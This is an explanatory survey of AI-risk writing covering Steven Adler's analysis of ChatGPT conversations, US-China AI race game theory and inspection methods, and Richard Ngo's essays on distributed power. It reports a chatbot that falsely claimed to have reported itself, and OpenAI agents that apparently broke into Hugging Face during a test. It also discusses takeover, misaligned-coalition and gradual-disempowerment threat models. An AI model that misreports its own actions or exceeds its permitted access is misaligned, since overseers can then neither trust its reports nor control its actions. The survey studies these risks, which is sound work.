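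Responding to Adler's findings on Brooks, an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson said the company had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts, and now encouraged breaks during long sessions. Encouraging breaks was close to one of Adler's suggestions. The spokesperson didn't explain why the support team had misunderstood Brooks or what OpenAI was doing with its classifiers.

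OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. By February 2026 it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It is hard to say how much Adler contributed to these measures, because OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and critical press coverage, and some of its changes came before his analysis of the Brooks transcript.

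### What an outsider can establish

Adler showed that ChatGPT could reinforce a man's delusions for three weeks and falsely claim to have reported itself, without any effective response from OpenAI. One transcript is enough to prove that this can happen, so reassuring averages could not refute the findings. OpenAI didn't dispute them.

A transcript can't show how often such things happen. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long conversations with chatbots, three of them involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimate implied that hundreds of thousands of people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania every week. Journalists and researchers learn only about cases that someone reports, while OpenAI counted conversations that contained warning signs, whether or not the chatbot had made anything worse, which only the company could do.

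Researchers at Stanford analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes a common pattern they found. A user brings up a grandiose or paranoid idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the idea grows because nobody pushes back. The study makes Brooks's case look much less unusual. But the researchers found many of these people through a support group and press reports, so the study can't show what share of all users are at risk.

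Researchers who lack real conversations to study can simulate them. A team at MIT used 18 publicly reported cases to create more than 2,000 scenarios and had another AI model classify the harms, according to MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis*. Pat Pataranutaporn, who led the work, knew the approach sounded absurd and presented it as a first step until better data became available. A simulation can show how a model reacts to a certain kind of user, but not whether a real person would have recovered.

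The cause of a user's delusions is the hardest thing to establish from outside. Delusions also develop in people who have never used a chatbot, and people who are becoming unwell may use chatbots more. *You're Not Crazy*, a psychiatric case report, describes a woman who recovered from delusions that had involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. She later found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" but relapsed anyway. By then she had been sleeping badly, and her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant. Her chat logs alone would have made the chatbot look far more important than it may have been. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, hope to learn more by studying such logs.

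Adler's experience at OpenAI gave him advantages that few outsiders have. He knew what tests the company could have run, recognised the false claim about reporting, and got an answer when he asked about it. He still needed that answer, because even a careful reader with the complete transcript couldn't have been certain that ChatGPT lacked the ability to report a conversation.

### Later models and Adler's newer work

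Newer versions of ChatGPT handle delusional users better, though not reliably. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with the same invented user, who had symptoms of psychosis. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude slowed the conversation down, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. Using the same user for every model makes the comparison fairer than comparing transcripts from different people. A single case can also mislead, since Gemini did poorly in this test but had helped Brooks see through ChatGPT's claims. Gemini probably had an advantage in his case because it evaluated his theory without weeks of enthusiastic conversation beforehand.

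In March 2026, however, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reported that ChatGPT still often responded inappropriately to prompts that suggested psychosis. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be much better than GPT-4o and still fail often enough to matter when more than 900 million people use it each week.

Adler's 2026 writing has moved on to larger risks. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* notes that when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic in February, he called the situation "The dawning of authoritarian AI". He has also defended safety warnings against the charge that they are marketing. Much of his work since 2025 is about competition between companies and countries.

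Adler returned to the question of what OpenAI discloses in a 2026 essay, *OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered* (listed in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Steven Adler*). He was responding to reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published on 26 August about how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In April 2025 he had urged AI companies to monitor their internal use of their models, including for signs of deception. The break-in made that advice look well judged, although it happened during a test and not in everyday work.

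Adler's 2025 methods are of little use for an incident like this. The agents were running inside OpenAI, so he couldn't rerun the test for 25 cents, and there was no user like Brooks to send him the transcript.

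## Steven Adler and others against treating AGI as a race with China

In spring 2025, a few months after calling the race to build AGI a gamble, Adler published one essay on competition between the United States and China and another on competition between companies. In the essay on China, he argues against treating AGI as a race that one of the two countries must win by building it first.

### The case for winning

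Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for the race framing in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, and uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even be enough to defeat a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

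Aschenbrenner also argues that no dictator should have this power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or join a coup. A ruler with obedient robots wouldn't have that problem and might stay in power forever. Aschenbrenner says he wants a free society because he doesn't know what the right values are, and people in a free society can still correct their mistakes.

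His other reason for wanting a lead is safety. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months making sure it can control its AI, but a country only two months ahead would be too afraid of being overtaken to do the same. He considers an early safety treaty "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could win by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret project could be enough to win. He would therefore offer China a deal only when the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

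This gives even people who care mainly about safety a reason to want an American lead. But the plan is most dangerous just before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner himself writes that countries about to fall permanently behind would have a big incentive to disable the leader's data centres first.

### Why arriving first isn't enough

While working on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, Adler often thought about what would follow an American victory. In *Contain and Verify*, published in May 2025, he supposes that the United States builds powerful AI before China and does so safely. Finishing first would not settle the matter as it does in a race, because China would still have its researchers and data centres and could build a similar system later.

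Adler concludes that a good outcome for the United States may require containment, which means stopping China from ever reaching certain levels of AI capability. His example is an AI that can disrupt the command and control of American nuclear weapons. Such an AI would be a serious danger even if it worked only a small percentage of the time, and having a more reliable American version to use against China wouldn't remove that danger. China has the same interest in stopping the United States from building such systems, so containment is mutual.

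The United States would also need to be able to confirm that China had given up, which Adler calls China "verifiably yielding". Otherwise China might continue in secret and eventually overtake the United States, or lose control of an AI built in a rush to catch up. Adler describes methods for confirming that another country isn't building AGI as "very understudied".

The United States might need a dominant lead to get China to yield. Adler considers such a lead far from assured, even if the United States could eventually outrace China. He therefore wants both countries to lower the stakes by cooperating on safety standards and "hardening" the world against powerful AI. Hardening could mean fixing flaws in important software before attackers find them.

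A commenter replied that no defence would work against superintelligence, just as the best human chess players can't beat the best chess programs. That is a serious objection to hardening as a permanent solution, but hardening could still help against weaker systems and give negotiators more time. Adler explained that he wanted people who plan to race to see how hard it would be to end the competition, and to notice that anything they would need to "win" would also help the two countries avoid the race.

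Aschenbrenner's plan also ends with a deal with China, and someone would have to check that China was keeping it. So even a reader who accepts his whole argument has a reason to develop verification methods now. He and his critics disagree about whether serious negotiations can begin before one side has won.

### The same problem between companies

Three weeks earlier, Adler had made a similar argument about companies in *Don't rely on a race to the top*. Anthropic popularised the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that a leading developer can make safety a selling point and so push its rivals to be safer. Adler agrees this sometimes works. When a model is unreliable, customers complain, and once one company fixes the problem, its competitors have to do the same.

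But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that everyone acts safely. He calls getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem". Anthropic often cites its safety framework as evidence that a race to the top can work, but Meta published its own framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Competition also works best on faults that customers notice and leave over, such as unreliable answers. A chatbot whose weights are easy to steal may not lose any users.

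Adler proposes "lifting up the floor", which means minimum safety practices for all frontier developers, backed by regulation. Two weeks before this essay, he had suggested one such practice, a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that companies that took the time to test wouldn't fall behind those that rushed.

A government can impose minimum safety rules on companies in its own country, but no authority can impose them on both the United States and China. Companies also use the contest with China to argue against such rules at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest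 risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Both men had a financial interest in saying this, but that doesn't settle whether safety rules would make America lose its lead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about a tenfold advantage in computing power and that safety rules would reduce it by 1% or 2%. At the tenfold annual gain Aschenbrenner assumed, a tenfold advantage would amount to a lead of about a year if both countries knew the same methods. Losing 2% of that advantage would shorten the lead by about three days. This is a good answer to the claim that testing and reporting rules would hand victory to China. It doesn't apply to a long halt, since stopping for six months would use up half the lead.

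### A game with two countries

The hypothetical payoffs below illustrate why slowing down is difficult when countries A and B each choose whether to race or to restrain their AI development. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. This assumes that neither can check on the other, so a promise to hold back changes nothing.

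Now suppose both countries agree to hold back, and inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a secret programme early enough for the other country to start racing and catch up. A cheat who is caught gets 1, and one who isn't gets 4. On average, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* and keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *d* is above one-third. If the inspectors catch 80% of cheats in time, cheating is worth 1.6.

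Good inspections still don't guarantee an agreement, because racing remains the best response to a rival who is certain to race. Each country also needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If the inspectors catch 80% of cheats, A does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance that B will too. If they catch half, that chance must be more than 50%. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that the two countries don't have to trust each other if a pact gives each enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

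Aschenbrenner objects that winning is worth far more than 4. If it is worth 10, cheating is the better choice unless inspectors catch it more than 78% of the time. But the value of winning also depends on whether the winner can control what it builds, so much of the dispute about China is about how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo told Patel in November 2026 that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. Someone who believes this might value winning at 2, in which case holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back, even without inspectors.

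### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could combine several methods, which differ in what they reveal.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centres and roughly how much power they draw | What the chips are computing |
| Tracking chips from factory to buyer | How many advanced chips a country has bought | Smuggled chips and chips it makes itself |
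| Site visits and interviews | Undeclared work at known sites | Secret sites and well-prepared staff |
| Secure logs on the chips | Whether a data centre is training a large model | Tampered hardware and small experiments |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Secret projects of almost any size | Anything their sources don't know about |

Satellites, chip tracking and spying already work to some extent. Secure logs that a hostile government would trust are still in development, and AVERI doesn't expect audits strong enough for a US-China agreement before late 2027.

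Limits based on computing power become less effective with time. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, training a forbidden model takes about a tenth as many chips after two years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects, which would mean examining more computers, and governments would be less and less willing to let foreigners do that.

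AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a similar concern about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in which countries deter one another from rushing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This requires countries to know how far their rivals have progressed, which the article argues is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous, since a country could fall behind by missing a secret project or attack a rival over one that doesn't exist.

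A commenter on Adler's essay suggested that poor security might help. If each country already spies on the other's labs, neither can easily hide a breakthrough, and both may find it easier to accept inspections. Better security might then make secret projects harder to detect. This is a reason to develop inspections along with security, though it doesn't make theft desirable.

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. Preparing these measures would be useful even if neither country has decided to slow down, because nobody can invent and test an inspection system during a crisis.

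### Whether China would reciprocate

People in AI often tell the journalist Derek Thompson that America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but can't because China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), he remarks that many of them begin by saying they aren't China experts.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing likes AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It says American law would force companies in the United States to obey a treaty, while Communist Party members would make sure China didn't, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. This is a strong objection to a treaty without inspections. It also points to a weakness in one with inspections, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers make cheating easier to detect in the United States than in China. In the example above, if the chance of detection were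 90% in America and 20% in China, cheating would be worth 1.3 to America and 3.4 to China, so China would cheat and the agreement would fail. A workable treaty would therefore need especially intrusive inspections in China, and the Chinese government would probably demand the same access in America.

Evidence from 2026 on China's intentions is mixed. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing and health care, and aren't aiming for AGI. If that is right, the race framing is wrong about at least one of the two countries, though Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to join the race once it realised what AGI would mean for its power.

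Chinese companies seem more interested in superintelligence than Brookings' description of the government suggests. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But it also describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with its own goals and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. However, the article didn't call for a slowdown and may not represent government policy.

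Days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record adds little detail. This is evidence that both governments will talk about AI, but it doesn't show whether either would let inspectors into its data centres.

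A blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu shows that the pressure to race can feel similar in China. Liu writes code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he keeps working because other companies would carry on without him, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share the most advanced AI widely. Aschenbrenner wants an American lead because he fears what China would do with superintelligence, but Liu's distrust of American companies gives him a reason to work against that lead.

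### How large the American lead is

The United States is spending far more on AI than China. Brookings puts the planned 2026 spending of the largest American cloud companies at $650 billion, against $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, for Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies. This overstates the gap because it compares several American companies with one Chinese company, but the gap is still very large. The spending figures so far point against Aschenbrenner's 2024 view that China might build bigger data centres than the United States. He thought so because China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

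This hasn't given the United States a correspondingly large lead in models. Brookings says the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more". That lead may still be useful, but it is probably much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner called healthy. By his argument, a country with such a short lead would struggle to stop for safety.

Chinese companies may stay close to American ones partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A company can do this with an American chatbot without access to its weights. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that US controls on chip exports have been "incredibly successful", and that Chinese labs remain close because of talent, loopholes in the controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". Anthropic competes with these labs and wants stronger protection from them, so its account isn't neutral.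 The paper also doesn't show how much of their progress comes from each cause.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because it requires a stronger model to copy. If Chinese labs depend on it heavily, faster American progress also speeds them up, and an American slowdown would slow them down to some extent. This weakens the claim that China would continue at full speed if the United States stopped. Theft is more dangerous, because a country with stolen weights or training methods could continue without further American help. Aschenbrenner thought someone could explain the key methods in a one-hour call, and Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep such secrets.

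Goldstein and Salib (2025) say in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American reasoning models and that collaboration is the rational response. Brundage also responded to R1, predicting in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that no one would monopolise superhuman AI. But in an interview with ChinaTalk, he complained about an article that treated DeepSeek as proof that export controls don't matter. These views are compatible, since a chip shortage can limit how many experiments a company runs and how many users it serves without stopping it from building a powerful model.

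If Brundage is right, the containment Adler proposes becomes harder, because an agreement between two governments is of limited use when many other countries and companies can soon build the same systems.

### Pressure and reassurance

In November 2026 Kokotajlo discussed US policy toward China with Ege Erdil, who considers an intelligence explosion much less likely than Kokotajlo does. According to Patel's summary, they agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a plan in which both countries take part in delaying superintelligence, and discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

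In the two-country example, antagonism is harmful because it makes each side less confident that the other would hold back. A Chinese official who thinks the United States wants permanent supremacy has little reason to believe it would stop just short of superintelligence.

But reassurance alone may not produce a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development and be willing to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual agreement on pace. If he is right, China would probably reject the deal that Aschenbrenner wants to offer after an American victory, unless it had no choice.

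Export controls could serve as this kind of threat, but only if China believes an agreement would loosen them. If the United States will keep them whatever China does, they still slow China down but give it no reason to negotiate. Loosening them is also risky, because China would then have more chips to use if it broke the agreement.

A commenter on Adler's essay couldn't think of any reason for China to yield. Adler replied that both countries could agree to develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration. Each would give up building it alone without having to accept that the other had won.

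## Richard Ngo on keeping power over AI distributed

If the United States and China agreed to develop powerful AI only together, as Adler suggests, someone would still have to control it. Richard Ngo has written a good deal about who controls AI since leaving OpenAI. He thinks the danger from advanced AI depends heavily on who holds it and what stops them from abusing it, so he treats AI governance as a political problem as well as a technical one.

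Altman personally recruited Ngo as OpenAI's in-house futurist, and Ngo told Manifold that they met fairly regularly. Ngo says the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 did more than anything else to make him think about politics. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter probably came second, because it amazed Ngo that $44 billion could buy so much power. *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*, a podcast episode from The Metagame, lists his current subjects as coalitions, virtue ethics and the foundations of cooperation.

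### The third wave

Ngo made his political argument in a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 American election, and published it the following year. He divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, a few people worked out the basic ideas, mostly in Oxford and on blogs. In the second, they and their allies raised money and founded organisations. The third began when their actions started to affect whole countries. His examples include government AI safety institutes and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement.

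Ngo thinks people in the third wave must care much more about whether their influence is good, because someone who shapes AI regulation can do enormous harm. A company founder, by contrast, can aim for a huge success because the worst outcome is usually that the company fails. He cites environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for climate change because it blocked nuclear power. Readers called this one-sided, and he conceded that saying it "caused" climate change without qualification was sloppy. He fears AI safety could go wrong in a similar way, for example by centralising control over AI and so making a takeover easier.

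Ngo attributes current politics to two forces. Technology increases the returns to talent, since one engineer at Google can now change a product that a billion people use. Meanwhile, bureaucracy keeps growing, partly because it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody takes the blame.

Some of his evidence about bureaucracy is weak. He showed a graph in which the American economy had grown by about 55% since 2000 and the EU's by 35%, and attributed the gap to regulation. A commenter pointed out that the American population had grown by about 20% and the EU's by 5%. If the American population had grown at the EU's rate, the economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 = 1.36), so population growth accounts for almost all of the gap. His argument about AI doesn't depend on this comparison, though.

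### Anarchy or concentrated power

According to Ngo, each force makes people fear a different danger from AI, and their remedy for each danger makes the other worse.

| | AI risk as anarchy | AI risk as concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Who might abuse AI | Terrorists and other small groups | Governments and large AI companies |
| Example | A person with little training builds a biological weapon | A few officials shape what everyone's AI tells them |
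| Usual remedy | Regulation and central control | Openness and decentralisation |
| Danger of the remedy | The controllers seize power | Nobody can stop a dangerous user |

Ngo associates the fear of anarchy with Democrats and East Coast institutions, and the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and Musk. He leans towards the second fear and describes his politics as right-wing. A commenter replied that many people on the left already distrust AI companies because of their unaccountable power. Ngo accepted this, but thought political insiders would find it hard to oppose the growth of state power. The party labels will probably become outdated sooner than the rest of his analysis, which doesn't depend on them.

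Ngo recommends designing AI regulation more like a constitution. The framers of the US Constitution used checks and balances to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He thinks an agency that simply approves or vetoes AI systems wouldn't be enough. He also wants governments to use AI in governing, for example to get a neutral opinion on a political dispute, but admits that he doesn't know what this would look like. Both sides would have to trust whoever trained the AI, and finding such a trainer is much the same problem as finding a neutral person to judge the dispute.

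In an October 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo proposes that instead of sorting AI risks into human misuse and AI misalignment, people speak of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to take power illegitimately. Once AI can act on its own, a criminal can misuse it by giving it a task, and from then on it looks much like an AI that chose to do harm, so the same monitoring could catch both. This framing helps someone guarding a data centre who can't tell who is in charge, but it helps less in deciding how to respond, because retraining the AI won't help if a general is giving it criminal orders.

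### How a dozen soldiers took a country

In early 2025 Ngo published *Power lies trembling*, an essay on three books, one of them Naunihal Singh's study of military coups. Singh interviewed people on both sides of the coups in Ghana, which had ten attempts between 1966 and 1983. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which officers mainly want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Other scholars often treat a coup as an election, which the more popular side wins, or as a battle, which the stronger side wins.

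This explains why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. The announcement can work even if nobody believes it, provided each officer thinks the others might. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers, partly because the government's broadcast warnings about him made it look weak. The Soviet plotters of 1991 included most of the government's senior members and had overwhelming force, but they let Boris Yeltsin reach the parliament, where he publicly defied them, and their coup failed.

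Ngo generalises this with threshold models, in which each person acts once enough others have. Suppose one of 100 officers will join a coup alone, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up joining. If the second officer instead waits for two people to join, the coup stops at one, even though the other 99 officers' thresholds are unchanged. Small changes in what people expect can therefore determine whether a regime survives.

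People can also keep supporting a policy in public after turning against it in private. Ngo takes an example from the economist Timur Kuran, who cites a 1970s study in which 18% of white Americans favoured segregation but 47% believed that most white Americans did.

The essay barely discusses AI, but it suggests two reasons to keep control of AI divided. One is Aschenbrenner's worry that obedient robots would protect a ruler from mutiny. The other is that a ruler who controlled the AI that people rely on for news could hide from them how many others were unhappy. Having several independent AI developers would make both problems less likely. But Rawlings's success suggests that dividing power among many people offers little protection if they all rush to join the apparent winner.

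Six months later Ngo added a postscript saying he had overemphasized popular revolt, because a revolution doesn't ensure the next government will be better. He had become more interested in building a just and well-governed coalition, though he wasn't yet sure what he meant by that.

### Elites that act together without a leader

The follow-up, *Elite coordination via the consensus of power*, is about how powerful people can act in step without a conspiracy. Ngo argues that they share a "consensus of power", the norms that everyone in the ruling elite knows the others will enforce. Someone who privately dislikes a norm may still punish those who break it, for fear of being punished in turn. His main example is what he calls wokeness, the progressive politics that spread through American institutions in the 2010s.

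Ngo also cites Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election. By his account, leading Democrats wanted Biden to withdraw, but none dared to say so first until a bad debate made it acceptable, and then they all spoke at once. Ngo argues that real conspirators would have replaced Biden with someone more electable than Kamala Harris. This is weak evidence against a conspiracy, because conspirators might also have chosen Harris, who as vice president could take over the campaign's money and staff.

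A commenter objected that scholars in the humanities have long described how a ruling class comes to share its ideas. Ngo admitted that he hadn't read much of that work, but said he wanted concepts informed by game theory. He doesn't have a formal model yet, and he says the threshold models from his earlier essay fit this case much less well, so for now the consensus of power is a plausible description of a pattern.

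If Ngo is right, the number of institutions with a say over AI doesn't reliably show how widely power is spread. Ten agencies and companies may make the same decisions if their leaders all fear the same criticism. Ngo says most advocates of AI governance tried to sound reasonable in Washington and didn't prepare for opinion to change quickly. After ChatGPT appeared, outsiders such as Yudkowsky did more than these advocates to bring AI risk into mainstream politics.

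Ngo's 2026 advice to lab employees who object to their company's conduct follows the same reasoning. He prefers quitting to staying and refusing to work, because everyone can see that a person has left and knows that others can see it too. Outsiders can't easily verify a protest inside the company, and a protester who still draws a salary can easily rationalise ending the protest.

Ngo ends the essay with the history of liberalism, which spread in Europe because people were tired of fighting wars over religion, and which restrained those who held power by force. He thinks social media has now given too much power to those who can spread ideas, and that the world needs a "liberalism 2.0" to restrain them without starting another culture war. He left its content to later posts.

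### An ideology for AGIs to follow

In a short post, Ngo sketches an ideology called "fractal empowerment", and in a separate outline for AI governance he proposes similar values for AGIs. Part of the ideology concerns virtues such as integrity and loyalty, which help weaker parties stick together. European colonisers often won by playing local groups against one another, and Ngo expects AIs to try the same with people.

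Ngo also wants powerful AIs to increase people's ability to act, rather than their welfare. A conqueror can more easily claim to be making its subjects better off than to be giving them power. He says the British conquered India with relatively little effect on most Indians' welfare. Famines killed millions under British rule, so this is a poor example, but his distinction doesn't depend on it.

The last part is a contract between generations. Each generation of AIs will want its more capable successors to treat it well, so it has a reason to treat its predecessors well, starting with humans. On this view, no company or government would have the final say over AGI, and AGIs would have a duty to preserve the power of everyone weaker than they are.

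The contract requires an AI to believe that its successors will follow its example. A commenter illustrated how demanding this kind of belief can be with a game in which two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 10. When the other player makes the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating yields 1 + 4*p* on average and betraying yields 10 − 8*p*, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above 75%. An AI that expected to stay in charge forever would expect no successors, so it would not have this reason to treat people well.

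### Losing influence without a takeover

Ngo mostly writes about people or AIs who try to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any such attempt. Its co-authors include David Duvenaud, who used to work at Anthropic. The paper points out that people influence society directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose their indirect influence and their direct influence weakens.

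In the economy, people lose their jobs and their role in business decisions. AI-generated material takes over more of the culture and may exploit human weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient AI bureaucracy that doesn't need its citizens to take part. Nobody has to plan any of this, since each company that replaces its staff may just be keeping up with its competitors. Aligning each AI with its owner's wishes wouldn't be enough to prevent it, because those wishes contribute to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

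*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first because it gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says social media algorithms have already shifted elections, though researchers still dispute the size of such effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. It doesn't count relying on an AI's advice as disempowerment unless the advice distorts people's view of reality or their values, or leads them to act against those values.

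Oil-dependent countries give some idea of what could happen to the state. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments neglect their citizens because they don't need their labour, and says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The poverty claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, but they may be better examples because many of their citizens live comfortably and still have little say in government. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests protections need to be in place before governments stop depending on people's work.

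*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues against *Gradual Disempowerment* that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Pensioners, for instance, have a lot of political influence in many democracies although most of them don't work. But they live alongside workers, soldiers and police who would resist if a government cancelled elections, and full automation would leave no human workers, soldiers or police to do so.

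Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenario leaves out conflict. The scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising. Ngo's threshold models support this objection, since anger can build up unseen and then break out suddenly. Timing matters, however, because strikes and mutinies work only while someone needs the strikers and the soldiers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that delegating decisions, which people do all the time, threatens humanity's future only when they permanently lose the means to take those decisions back.

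Spreading AI among many owners doesn't solve this problem. A thousand competing companies may replace their workers faster than five would, and each would have less freedom to hold back. A central authority could slow this, but its leaders might also stop needing the public.

### Why many holders are hard to restrain

The main objection to distributed power is that one reckless or malicious holder of a dangerous AI is enough to cause a disaster. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk is about 0.5% with five holders and about 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

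Restricting AI to five holders may create a separate risk that they use their position to seize power. If that risk is 5% a year, the total risk of catastrophe with five holders is about 5.5% a year. Suppose wider distribution would eliminate the risk of a power grab, and the two disasters are equally bad. The total risk would then reach 5.5% at about 56 holders. These numbers are invented, but they show that dividing control among a few dozen institutions is very different from publishing a model's weights for everyone.

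In OpenAI's early days, Sutskever warned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that most of the defences Dario Amodei proposes assume that bad actors can't get the model's weights, which they can by default if the model is open.

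Ngo answered much of this in his July 2024 *Twitter thread on open-source AI*. He starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source because it has driven technical progress for decades and helps researchers study how models work. He takes bioterrorism seriously but thinks people worry about it too much compared with what governments might do. He said in his October talk that the worst biological weapons probably come from militaries, which will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes it. He also doubts that a rogue open model could gain much power by spreading across the internet, and worries more about AIs working inside powerful institutions.

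Ngo's own example of a more central danger, North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people, partly undermines this answer. The United States and China can build advanced AI without open models, but North Korea would probably have to steal or download it. Ngo also concedes that attack may outpace defence in the long run, because engineers can strengthen infrastructure but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

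Partly for this reason, he wouldn't release everything at once. He wrote that open models would ideally be a year or two behind the best closed ones, to give the world time to prepare, and he believed they already were. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the gap has been about six months for several years, and argues that even this would be enough time to prepare if the closed models were aligned. But the first COVID vaccines took about 11 months to develop, so six months might not be enough against an engineered disease.

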